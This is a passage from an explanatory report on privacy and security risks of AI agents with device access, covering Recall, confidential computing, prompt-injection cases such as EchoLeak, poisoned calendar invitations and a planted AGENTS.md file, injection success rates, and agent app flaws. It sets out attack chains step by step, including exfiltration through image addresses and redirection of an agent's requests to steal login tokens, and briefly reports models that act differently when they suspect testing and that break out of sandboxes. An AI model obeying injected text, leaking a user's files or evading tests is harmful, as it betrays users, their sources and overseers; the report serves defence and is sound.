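Signal Desktop blocks Recall from capturing its messages by default on Windows 11. It marks its window as copy-protected, as film streaming services do, so screenshots of it come out blank. A snapshot can keep the text only if the user has turned the protection off, perhaps because it interfered with a screen magnifier, or if the message is in an app without such protection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats* repeats Signal's warning that Recall could keep such messages "indefinitely". This overstates the risk under the default settings, because Recall eventually deletes old snapshots to free space, but a message that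 its sender expected to disappear after an hour could still be kept for three months.

Deleted messages can remain on a device even without an AI agent. Until April 2026, iPhones kept the text of notifications in a cache after the original message had expired or the user had deleted it. Techlore reported that police forensic tools recovered Signal messages from this cache. Apple fixed the fault in iOS 26.4.2, including for messages from before the update. Apple could do this because it controlled the cache, but when an agent has copied a notification into its own memory, the fix depends on the agent's maker.

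### Instinct and the revoked mailbox

Withdrawing a permission stops an agent from reading more data but doesn't necessarily delete what it has already read, as users of Instinct appear to have found.

Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology, connects to email, messages and calendars and can also take in audio, location and what is on the screen. According to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, users reported that Instinct retained and summarised their emails even after they had revoked its access. The assistant was still open only to invited testers when TechCrunch wrote about it.

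These are second-hand reports from users, and they don't establish what happened. Instinct may have summarised copies it made while it still had permission. That would be poor design, or at least poor explanation, but it would not require new access to the mailbox. If it kept fetching new mail, the revocation failed, which would be much worse. A user could check which happened by revoking access, sending herself an email with an unusual phrase, and then asking the agent about it.

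Either way, she should delete the agent's memory and conversation history as well as the connection. She may still be unable to undo AI training on her data. Instinct's terms give the company a broad, perpetual licence to train AI models on users' material, and deleting an email doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

### What the companies say about data that leave the device

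A model that runs on the laptop can answer without sending the page anywhere. The most capable models need more memory and computing power than a phone or laptop has, so companies run them in data centres, and the agent has to send the page there.

Of the four large companies, Microsoft makes the simplest promise about its product, Recall. Recall analyses and stores snapshots on the device without an internet connection, and neither sends them to Microsoft nor lets the company view them. The exceptions are small. Windows may send diagnostic data, depending on the user's settings, and a user who reports a problem can attach screenshots. Recall also occasionally fetches a website's icon for the timeline, so the laptop may contact a site again after the researcher has closed it, and someone monitoring a hotel network could notice. In the European Economic Area, she can export her snapshots to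 other apps, once or continuously. The export is encrypted, but an app with her export code can read it, and the enclave does not protect that copy. Microsoft's promise about Recall does not cover the company's cloud products.

Apple runs its AI features partly on the device and partly on its own servers. MacRumors (2026) reported in May, before the new Siri was released, that Google's Gemini models would power it and that the Siri app would show earlier conversations, with an option to delete them automatically. For confidentiality, who owns the servers matters more than who made the model. Apple and Google stated in January 2026 that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system. When Apple introduced that system in 2024, it promised to use each request only to answer it, keep nothing on the server afterwards and give its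 staff no way to read the request.

Google's terms have been less protective for ordinary chats. In its 2025 privacy notice for the Gemini apps, Google said that human reviewers read some conversations and that it could keep those conversations for up to three years, even if the user deleted her history. It told users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. In November 2025, Google announced a more protected service, Private AI Compute, at first for a few features on its Pixel phones. Both the notice and the service predate Gemini Intelligence. A lawyer whose phone runs Gemini Intelligence needs to know whether the ordinary chat terms or the protections of Private AI Compute apply to a given request, and she can't tell from the name "Gemini".

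Meta's Muse keeps each user's data in a separate virtual machine. This isolates the data from other customers but doesn't by itself prevent Meta from accessing it, because Meta runs the underlying computers. Meta says that Muse remembers what matters to a person and can act on details mentioned only once. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the content and advertisements they see in most countries. That policy is older than Muse, so it doesn't establish what Meta may do with mail that Muse reads. A professional would need to check Muse's own terms for that before connecting a mailbox.

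### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Customers can't inspect a company's servers, so they have to trust the company to follow its privacy policy. Confidential computing replaces part of that trust with a technical check. Designs differ, but the server's processor generally encrypts a section of memory so that the server's own operating system and administrators can't read it. Remote attestation lets the user's device verify what is running there before it sends anything.

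1. The chip's maker puts a secret signing key into each processor and publishes the means to verify its signatures.
2. When the server loads software into the protected memory, the processor computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software at all.
3. The phone sends the server a random number. The processor signs a statement with this number, the fingerprint and a public encryption key whose private half exists only in the protected memory. The random number shows that the statement is fresh and not a recording of an old one.
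4. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the transcript page with that public key. The provider's network carries the page, but only the software in the protected memory can decrypt it.
6. The model produces an answer, and the software encrypts it for the phone. If the designers wrote it to do so, it then erases the page.

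A successful check proves that a genuine processor is running software with a particular fingerprint, but not that the software is harmless. A program that saved every page to a disk would also have a valid fingerprint, so somebody independent has to examine the approved version. This is why Apple publishes its server software for researchers to inspect. The check also depends on the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from the protected memory of Intel and AMD systems using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The check covers only what happens inside the server. Once the answer returns to the phone, the agent may write it into its memory, and if the agent passes the text to a connector, the other service receives it under its own terms.

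Signal's objection would stand even if the hardware were flawless. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AI providers would still decide how much privacy users got. Without any input from Signal, the provider chooses which requests go to the protected servers and which to ordinary ones, writes the list of approved software, and can later approve a new version that keeps more data. With a built-in agent, the same company usually supplies the phone that checks the servers, and in Apple's case the server's chips as well.

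Confidential computing is still useful. If a provider has to publish each approved software version in a log that it can't quietly rewrite, outsiders can notice a change for the worse, whereas an ordinary server can start keeping data without anyone outside knowing. Confidential computing also protects against a curious employee or a thief who has broken into the provider's network, which are realistic dangers for many users. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reports that Apple objects to giving rival assistants the same deep access in the EU because, it argues, its own architecture limits risks that a competitor's might not. If Apple is right, the protection a message gets depends on which company's assistant processes it, which is close to Signal's complaint.

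Keeping all the data on the device would avoid sending it to a server, but that would answer only part of the objection. Signal pointed out in 2025 that a local model with the right permissions could scan a user's documents and build a profile of her for advertisers. A local copy would also be on the laptop if someone seized it. The man at the port authority gains little from the researcher's device checking a server's fingerprint before sending his words, because he can't see the result and had no say in whether an agent should read the transcript at all.

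## How hostile text takes control of an agent

An attacker can get the researcher's interviews without breaking into her laptop. He can hide instructions in a document and wait for her agent to read and follow them, a technique called prompt injection.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Everything the agent reads, including a stranger's email or a web page, enters the same context window as the researcher's request.

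Developers add labels to the context window to mark where the user's request begins and which text came from a tool, and AI companies train their models to give the request more authority than text from tools. But the labels are part of the input, and training only makes the model likely to respect them. Text from a tool also has to influence the agent's next step, or the agent couldn't use what it looked up.

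Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form that asks for a name, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the name as a command. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has pointed out that language models have no such remedy. A model has to interpret an email to summarise it, and it interprets any instructions in the email by the same process.

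It is also hard to say which text should count as an instruction. If the editor writes "please send me the draft by Friday", the researcher may well want her agent to act on that instruction. The same sentence from a stranger could be an attack. Whether the agent should act depends on who wrote the sentence and what the researcher wants, which may not be clear from the words.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that such agents operate as "mixed-trust by default", because one stream of observations can contain the user's wishes, harmless menu text and an attacker's words. Screenshots make the problem worse. A mail connector can at least provide the runtime with a message's sender, whereas a screenshot may show a researcher's notes, an advertisement and a stranger's chat message in one picture.

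Microsoft calls the attack cross-prompt injection, or XPIA. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the post that introduced its own file-handling agent, it warned that "malicious content embedded in UI elements or documents can override agent instructions". Microsoft says this could lead to data exfiltration, which is the transfer of data to someone not entitled to it, or the installation of malware. It repeats the warning on the support page for its Windows agent features and recommends that users read it before turning the features on.

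### From a document to a stolen file

Products differ, but a theft by prompt injection generally goes like this.

1. The attacker puts instructions where the agent will find them, such as an email, a footnote in a PDF, the description of a calendar entry or a comment on a web page. An image works too, because many models can read text in pictures. The text may be too pale or too small for a person to notice, or plainly visible on page 40 of a document that nobody reads to the end.
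2. The researcher makes an ordinary request, for example for a summary of the day's mail.
3. The runtime adds the attacker's text to the context window along with the rest of the mail, and the model takes it for part of the task.
4. The model calls a tool that searches for interview transcripts. The agent has permission to read those files, so the runtime carries out the search and adds the result to the context window.
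5. A further tool call sends the transcript out. An email would do, but so would a visit to a web page. To load a page or a picture, a program sends its address to a server, and the address can include words copied from the transcript. The attacker owns the server and finds the words in its log.
6. The agent finishes the summary, and the researcher gets what she asked for.

The attack can fail if the model ignores the instructions, a filter catches them, or the product asks the researcher to approve the last step and the researcher refuses. But the operating system's permissions don't stop it, because an authorised program has opened a file it is allowed to open and contacted a website, which it does routinely.

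### The three conditions for theft

Theft of this kind requires an agent that can read private data, takes in content from untrusted sources, and can send information out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. If any one is missing, hostile text may still mislead the agent, but it can't make it send a private file to the attacker.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* (2026) presents a related principle, the Rule of Two. An agent should have at most two of three high-risk capabilities in a single session, and a person should supervise it if it needs all three. The rule's third capability is broader than Willison's because it includes changing files and settings as well as communicating externally. It therefore covers sabotage that sends nothing off the laptop, such as inserting a false admission into a draft.

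A single mailbox can meet all three conditions, because it holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone who knows the address, and sends mail. According to a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36 per cent of consumers have given an agent access to their email and 31 per cent to messaging apps.

Research meets the conditions more fully than most work does. The researcher's private data are her interviews and legal advice. She also works from untrusted content. She publishes an address so that strangers can write to her, opens attachments from people she has never met, and reads the websites of organisations that may dislike her work. She also has to send material to an editor, a lawyer and sources in several places. An office could tell its staff not to open documents from strangers, but a journalist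 who followed that rule would miss leaked documents.

An attacker who targets a particular professional can tailor the bait to her work. For example, the attacker could send her an invitation to a conference in her field with a long programme attached, which she would be likely to ask an agent to summarise.

The Rule of Two applies to a single session, but agent memory can carry an attack from one session to another. On Monday, a hostile web page may leave a note in the agent's memory that takes effect on Wednesday, when the agent opens the transcripts. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four kinds of attack that research teams demonstrated within ten days in July 2026.

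### EchoLeak and the calendar invitations

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from an organisation's mail, files and chats. The attacker sent an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything.

The email got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions because it was worded as advice to its human reader and never mentioned an AI. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot's search retrieved the email as relevant. The model followed the email's instructions, took sensitive information from the context window and put it into the address of an image. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but Aim's researchers had found a link format that it missed. The browser then requested the image automatically. The browser was supposed to load images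 only from approved addresses, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration, and the chain of weaknesses it depended on no longer works. It is still instructive because a single email got through the defences Copilot had at every stage.

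Two months later, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair published *Invitation Is All You Need*, which describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistant. They hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. Google Calendar can add an invitation to a calendar before the recipient responds, so anyone with the victim's email address could place text there. The instructions reached the model when the user asked Gemini about the week's appointments.

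In some versions, the hidden text delayed the action until the user sent a harmless reply such as "thanks", which made it look as though the user had prompted it. The researchers got Gemini to delete appointments, start a video call, open web pages that revealed the user's location, and operate the lights, window shutters and boiler in a connected home. They also extracted email subject lines. They had told Google in February, and by the time they published, Google had added more confirmations and filters for suspicious content. Google said it knew of no malicious use.

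Sharing a calendar with an agent can be riskier than it seems. In these attacks, the calendar provided the untrusted content, while Gemini's other connections provided the private data and a way to send it out.

### The file in the Downloads folder

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the firm Forever Security found a text file called AGENTS.md on a customer's computer. The file was aimed at Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Programmers put files with this name in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work on the project. This one looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained an instruction to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation.

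Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run commands on the user's own computer, so a hijacked agent can do considerable damage. Nobody knows how the file arrived, but Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, point out that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything or giving permission. Operating systems require the user's confirmation before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file.

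The pair tested the attack on both agents, mostly with a harmless substitute that only opened a calculator. Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. When the user opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it changed its settings and installed the package in more than 90 per cent of attempts. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders also ran the attacker's command. The file's length helped the attack, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

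Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different file for it. The file presented a settings change as part of the setup for a company's internal gateway. In about half the tests, Claude Code made the change, which sent its requests to a server the researchers controlled instead of to Anthropic. Each request carried the user's login token, a digital key that keeps the user signed in, which the researchers could use to take over the account. An agent's requests also contain its context window, so an attacker with such a server would receive any documents the agent read afterwards.

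The success rates come from Forever, which sells protection against such attacks. They also apply only when someone opens an agent in the Downloads folder, which is an unusual place to write software, though a person might naturally open an agent there for help with PDFs. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports the researchers' view that OpenAI and Anthropic have no bug to fix, because the agents are designed to follow such files.

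Filters can also react too late. Salt Labs, another group of security researchers, sent an email with hidden instructions to Manus, a hosted agent connected to Gmail. According to TechRadar, Manus recognised plain versions of the attack and warned the user. When the researchers disguised the instructions as an unusual form of program code, Manus decoded the text, and decoding it ran the code on Manus's server. Manus warned the user only afterwards. The flaw has since been fixed.

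### What training and filters do

AI companies defend against prompt injection in two main ways. One is to train the model on examples of the attack and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. This makes the model less likely to obey instructions in a tool result, but it may still obey them.

The other defense is to put filters around the model. In Anthropic's products, probes inspect what tools return and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Some products add a classifier that checks the model's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode.

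How much a filter helps depends heavily on its quality. In Anthropic's browser tests of late 2025, an attacker with 100 attempts per test environment succeeded in 8.0 per cent of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 without added safeguards. Anthropic's older safeguards reduced this to 7.6 per cent, and its improved ones to 1.4 per cent.

A filter also has to let ordinary mail through. Professionals often email each other requests to send, change or delete something, and a filter that flagged all of them would make the agent useless for reading mail. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter by resembling such a request.

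### Success rates in 2026

The most detailed published figures come from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report Anthropic issued with the model in July 2026. The table shows results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts. A scenario is one test situation, and it counts as broken if at least one attack attempt succeeds.

| Setting | Attempts | Attacker | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
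| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed tasks (benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan) | Up to 15 | Uses texts that had worked against several models | 0.2% after 1 attempt, 2.0% after 15 | Not given |
| Writing code | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Practised on the same scenarios with earlier models | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios (probes) |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Optimised directly against the test scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario (probes) |
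| Using a web browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Professional testers, whose text the agent always reads | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None (auto mode) |

These are large improvements on the previous model, Opus 4.8, which failed in 31.5 per cent of the browser attempts without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the zero in the last row, which applies only with auto mode on. Even then, 129 scenarios can't rule out a rare weakness. If 2.3 per cent of such situations were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still include no vulnerable ones about one time in twenty.

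Auto mode accounts for much of the browser result, having reduced Opus 4.8's rate from 31.5 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, did almost as badly without safeguards, at 29.7 per cent, and its rate also fell to zero with them.

The results for operating a computer through its screen are more relevant to an OS-level agent, and the filters helped much less in those tests. They reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14 to 5.11 per cent, and attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in one scenario both with and without them. The test had only 14 scenarios, far fewer than the apps on an ordinary laptop.

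Other companies' models did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison and tested the other models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. The coding and screen results came from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also used Shade, notes that Shade was trained against Claude models and advises caution in using it to compare models.

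Tests from outside the large AI companies show that the success of an attack depends heavily on the task. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes attacks on agents that handle legal material. Overall, these attacks succeeded 65.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.2 running in OpenClaw and 12.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6 in the same software. One of the most effective redirected privileged messages to an unauthorised recipient and worked against GPT-5.2 in up to 88.2 per cent of cases. Another inserted damaging admissions into court filings. Both models are now old, but a lawyer whose office pays for a cheaper or older model may still be using a comparable one.

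An attack's success also depends on how the text reaches the agent. In *LivePI* (2026), injection by email succeeded between 2 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while injection through a group chat worked against every model tested. The paper attributes this at least partly to the way the agent handles chat messages, which a better model wouldn't necessarily change. Across 19 models without added defences, *INFUSE* (2026) found an average success rate of 19.6 per cent when a language model judged the outcomes and 15.4 per cent when fixed rules did.

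Figures for the newest models are less complete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched the bigger models in coding and computer-use tests but was weaker on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a screen.

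*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) found that hidden instructions succeeded 81.82 to 90.91 per cent of the time against agents that used OpenAI's GPT-6 generation to control robot arms. Those percentages correspond to nine and ten successes out of eleven, so the samples may have been tiny. The results are also weak evidence of how the same models behave when they handle a mailbox.

Anthropic has also noticed that its models sometimes suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two models Anthropic released in November suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

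### Why a low rate can still be too high

A researcher who uses an agent every day exposes it to hostile text more than once. Suppose that each hostile text has a probability p of succeeding and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Reducing the success rate to 0.1 per cent lowers this to about 10 per cent, but it rises to about 50 per cent after some 700 attempts.

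The formula can be far off because real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against that model of 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after a hundred. Starting from 4.7 per cent, the formula predicts 38 per cent after ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but more than 99 per cent after a hundred, which is far too high.

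An attacker's chance of succeeding over many attempts can't be calculated from the average success rate alone, because some scenarios are vulnerable and others aren't. In the screen test of Opus 5, 0.54 per cent of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 200 tries in each of the 14 scenarios should have produced at least one success in about nine of them, but all the successes came from one. About 7.5 per cent of attempts in that scenario succeeded, so an attacker with 200 tries was almost certain to succeed there.

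A user therefore can't treat 0.54 per cent as her own risk. If her combination of apps, files and habits resembles the vulnerable scenario, repeated attempts will probably succeed; otherwise, they may never succeed. She has no practical way to find out which case applies. The same clustering also endangers people who share a product, because a text that works against one user's agent is likely to work against many others. An attacker doesn't need to choose his victims, because, as Anthropic notes, a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it.

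### Attackers who adapt

Testing a model on a fixed set of known attacks shows how it handles those attacks, and it can do very well on them because its developers trained it on similar ones. A serious attacker tries an attack, looks at the model's response and changes the text.

*IterInject* (2026) automated this process against four models. The standard attack texts in an existing benchmark almost never succeeded. After the program revised them using feedback from its failures, 33 to 90 per cent succeeded, depending on the model. Against a version of Qwen, it needed fewer than three rounds of revision on average. The original benchmark therefore greatly understated how vulnerable these models were.

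*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each one got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Anthropic cites the paper as a reason for testing with adaptive attackers.

Anthropic argues that its tests deliberately favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up her agent, and repeated attempts increase the chance that somebody notices. This argument is fair for a criminal who sends the same email to a million people, but weaker for the researcher. A government agency that wants her sources can subscribe to the same agent, practise on its own copy with invented interviews, and send her only the attack that worked. It would still have to guess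 which apps she has connected and what her files are called, though a request for "interview transcripts" would be a reasonable guess.

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Training and filters reduce the number of successful attacks, which protects most people from most attackers, but they don't limit what the agent can do once an attack succeeds. Limiting the agent's actions requires restrictions outside the model, such as information-flow control, in which ordinary software controls where data may go regardless of what the model has read.

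## Software flaws, hostile add-ons and the agent's own errors

Even if the researcher stopped her agent from reading anything a stranger wrote, she could still lose her interviews. The agent has bugs, like any other program, and it may run add-ons written by people she has never heard of. It also makes mistakes of its own.

### Flaws in the agent program

An attacker who takes over a program can use every permission its user has granted it. Taking over a calculator app gains the attacker almost nothing. Patrick Wardle, founder of the Objective-See Foundation, a Mac security non-profit, compares an agent to a building's caretaker, who has the keys to every room.

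On 21 September 2026, less than two weeks after Meta released Muse, Wardle disclosed a flaw in its Mac app. Muse sends dictated requests to a server for transcription, and an attacker could exploit an undocumented setting that determined which server it used.

1. Malware runs on the Mac under the user's own account. It needs no special macOS permissions, according to Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*.
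2. The malware changes the setting to the address of the attacker's server.
3. The user dictates something. Muse sends it to the attacker, together with the authentication token that identifies the user's agent to Meta.
4. If the attacker is quick enough, he uses the token to give the agent orders of his own.

In one demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it. Other demonstrations involved writing malicious files to the disk and taking photographs, often without alerting the user. Wardle said an attacker wouldn't need to write an elaborate program to steal data, because "we can just leverage the AI assistant itself".

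Meta removed the setting from the released app within a day. TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* lists the attack's preconditions: access to the Mac, a user who dictates, and a Muse account with other apps connected to it. The connected apps are hardly an obstacle, since Muse is of little use without them. The attacker's main difficulty was getting onto the Mac.

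The flaw mattered even if the researcher's Mac already had malware on it, because malware alone doesn't give an attacker full access to a Mac. Malware in her account can copy many of her ordinary files, but macOS blocks it from opening the Messages database or recording the screen unless she grants it permission. A hijacked agent may already have those permissions. The token also extended the attack to accounts on remote servers and to her phone.

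On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app, which Wardle's foundation had also found. Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) relays the details from Wired. The app's components check each other's digital signatures so that no outside program can pose as one of them. But one component, a script interpreter, accepted commands without verifying them and could pass them into ChatGPT's main process.

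A further check on where a request came from looked at the program that had started the interpreter and the program that had started that one. Wardle's script got past it by launching the interpreter in a chain of three. The last copy then presumably had two genuine OpenAI programs above it, and the script was one level too far back for the check to find. His demonstration took about a dozen lines of code.

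An attacker could then read the conversations stored by the app and make ChatGPT open a browser or other sensitive apps. Clubic's *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations* explains that the user got no warning because macOS treated these requests as legitimate instructions from OpenAI's software. Clubic adds that the app runs outside a sandbox and that many users have given it Full Disk Access. Since August, the app has also offered an optional history of the user's clicks and typing, which OpenAI's servers summarize. According to Clubic, Cybersecurity News found that the summaries are in unencrypted files. If the researcher had turned this feature on, an intruder could have read summaries of her working days.

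The ChatGPT flaw has no known victims, and this attack also required malware on the Mac. OpenAI's spokesman conceded that the company needed to move faster on security. In early October, the company was still examining another report from Wardle, about the link between ChatGPT and Dots.

An employer may not know which staff are exposed to such flaws. Columbus found that corporate security teams could not see in one place what Muse could access, and IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* notes that employees at some organisations keep company information on their own phones. A hospital, for example, could tell its doctors to update Muse, but it might not know which of them use it.

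### How malware gets onto the Mac

Both of Wardle's attacks start with malware, which people often install themselves. In a trick called ClickFix, a web page persuades visitors to paste a command into their computer, supposedly to fix a problem or install something. Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a big hit* reports that Wardle found a variation of this trick that could be enough to hijack a Muse account. *Meta’s Muse AI assistant has a zero-day* (Arntz, 2026) likewise describes the attack as a simple terminal command.

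Criminals also exploit interest in AI agents to trick people into installing malware. Huntress' *Fake Claude Install Guide Leads to MacSync Stealer and RAT* describes a victim who searched Google for how to install Claude on a Mac and clicked on a sponsored result, which led to a shared conversation on Claude's own website that looked like an Apple Support installation guide. The victim followed its instructions to paste a command into Terminal, which installed the MacSync malware. The web address was genuine, so the usual advice to check it would not have helped.

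MacSync works in six stages and includes a separately signed helper program built only to obtain the Screen Recording permission. Its makers evidently thought the permission was worth considerable effort. An OS-level agent on a Mac may already have this permission, and a flaw like those Wardle found would let an attacker use it without the helper.

### Compromised suppliers

Even users who download ChatGPT only from OpenAI depend on code that OpenAI gets from others. On 31 March 2026, attackers with suspected links to North Korea compromised Axios, a code library that many programmers build into their software. An automated process at OpenAI then downloaded and ran the malicious version, as Insider.gr's *OpenAI* reports, citing Reuters. This process had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps.

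Anyone with the certificate could have signed a fake ChatGPT app as though it came from OpenAI, and users might have given it the same permissions as the real one. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway and ended support for older versions of its Mac apps on 8 May. It also blocked new notarisation of apps signed with the old certificate. Notarisation is Apple's check on software before distribution, and macOS blocks apps without it by default, though users can override the block.

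A second compromised library affected two OpenAI employees' devices in May. Engadget's *The ChatGPT desktop app for Mac just got hit* reports that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from the company's code repositories and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to user data.

The attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, did reach users. Cline's developers used Claude to sort the reports that people filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and anyone could start a Claude session by filing one. On 28 January 2026, an attacker filed a report with a prompt injection in its title, which resembled a performance report but contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the update installed OpenClaw, with full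 system access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

The hostile text went to an agent at Cline, so the victims could not have avoided the attack by being careful about what their own agents read. They had installed an official update, following standard security advice. Updates are still necessary, because they also delivered the fixes for both of Wardle's flaws.

### OpenClaw and its skills

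Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by May 2026, about six months after its release. Five were critical and 41 were high severity, which is a lot of serious flaws for a program with access to people's files and mail. Many people look for flaws in OpenClaw because its code is public and it's one of the most popular projects on GitHub, so the count doesn't establish that it's less secure than a commercial agent with fewer catalogued vulnerabilities.

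Some users have also exposed their agents by misconfiguring them. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, searched briefly and found hundreds of OpenClaw's browser-based administration pages open to the internet. An intruder could exploit one of these pages without malware or an injected prompt. In a post on X quoted by Krebs on Security, O'Reilly said the intruder could take every credential the agent uses, as well as months of private messages and attachments from every connected service.

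OpenClaw's add-ons, known as skills, pose a separate risk. They consist mainly of written directions for a task, such as which tools to use and in what order, but can also include programs. A skill can therefore attack by running malicious code or by giving the model malicious directions. Reviewing the text in advance cannot fully show what a skill will do, because the model selects tools at runtime and the same skill can lead to different tool calls in different contexts.

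According to Pirch and colleagues, VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. By May, marketplaces offered more than a million skills, so the known malicious ones were a tiny share. That share matters less for a professional with unusual needs. If the researcher wants a skill that transcribes interviews in a particular language, she may have only two or three to choose from, and whichever she picks will receive the interviews.

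### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues also tested whether agents of this type could withstand fairly simple attacks. They chose the most popular project in each of four categories and installed each on its own virtual machine. Before every test, they restored the machine to the same clean state. They monitored it from within the operating system, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's answer to tell whether an attack had succeeded.

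The attacks came either from a malicious skill or from a person allowed to exchange messages with the agent. Each attack was tried up to three times and counted as successful if any attempt worked.

| Agent | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | Many features, few restrictions | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper from Nvidia | 11 | 5 | 0 |
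| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as a main aim | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Deliberately small program | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Of the attacks that could be tried, 7 out of 12 succeeded against IronClaw and 7 out of 15 against Nanobot. Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw, in some cases because it lacked the feature they target. Nanobot's result depends on a sandbox that is off by default, which the researchers turned on as Nanobot's documentation recommends.

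Two attacks worked against all four agents. In one, a person who was allowed to message the agent extracted another person's conversation with it. This matters if several people share an agent. For example, if the researcher lets her sources arrange interviews by writing to her agent, one source could read what another had written. In the other attack, the agent sent messages to outsiders, although these agents are designed to reply only to people who write to them.

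Sandboxing clearly helped. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default, and the testers could overwrite its program code and steal stored credentials. Both attacks failed against the other three agents. But small gaps in the protection still let the testers change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's standing instructions.

The tests show that these attacks are possible but don't measure how often they happen. They mostly used default settings and a single open model from the Qwen family. When the researchers repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, some after changes to the wording. This supports their view that the weakness is mainly in the software around the model. An attacker would still have to get a skill installed or be among the people the agent accepts messages from.

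### Changes to the agent's own files

An agent's later behaviour depends on files that it can often change itself, including its memory, standing instructions and settings. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an attacker who has hijacked an agent uses it to tamper with those files.

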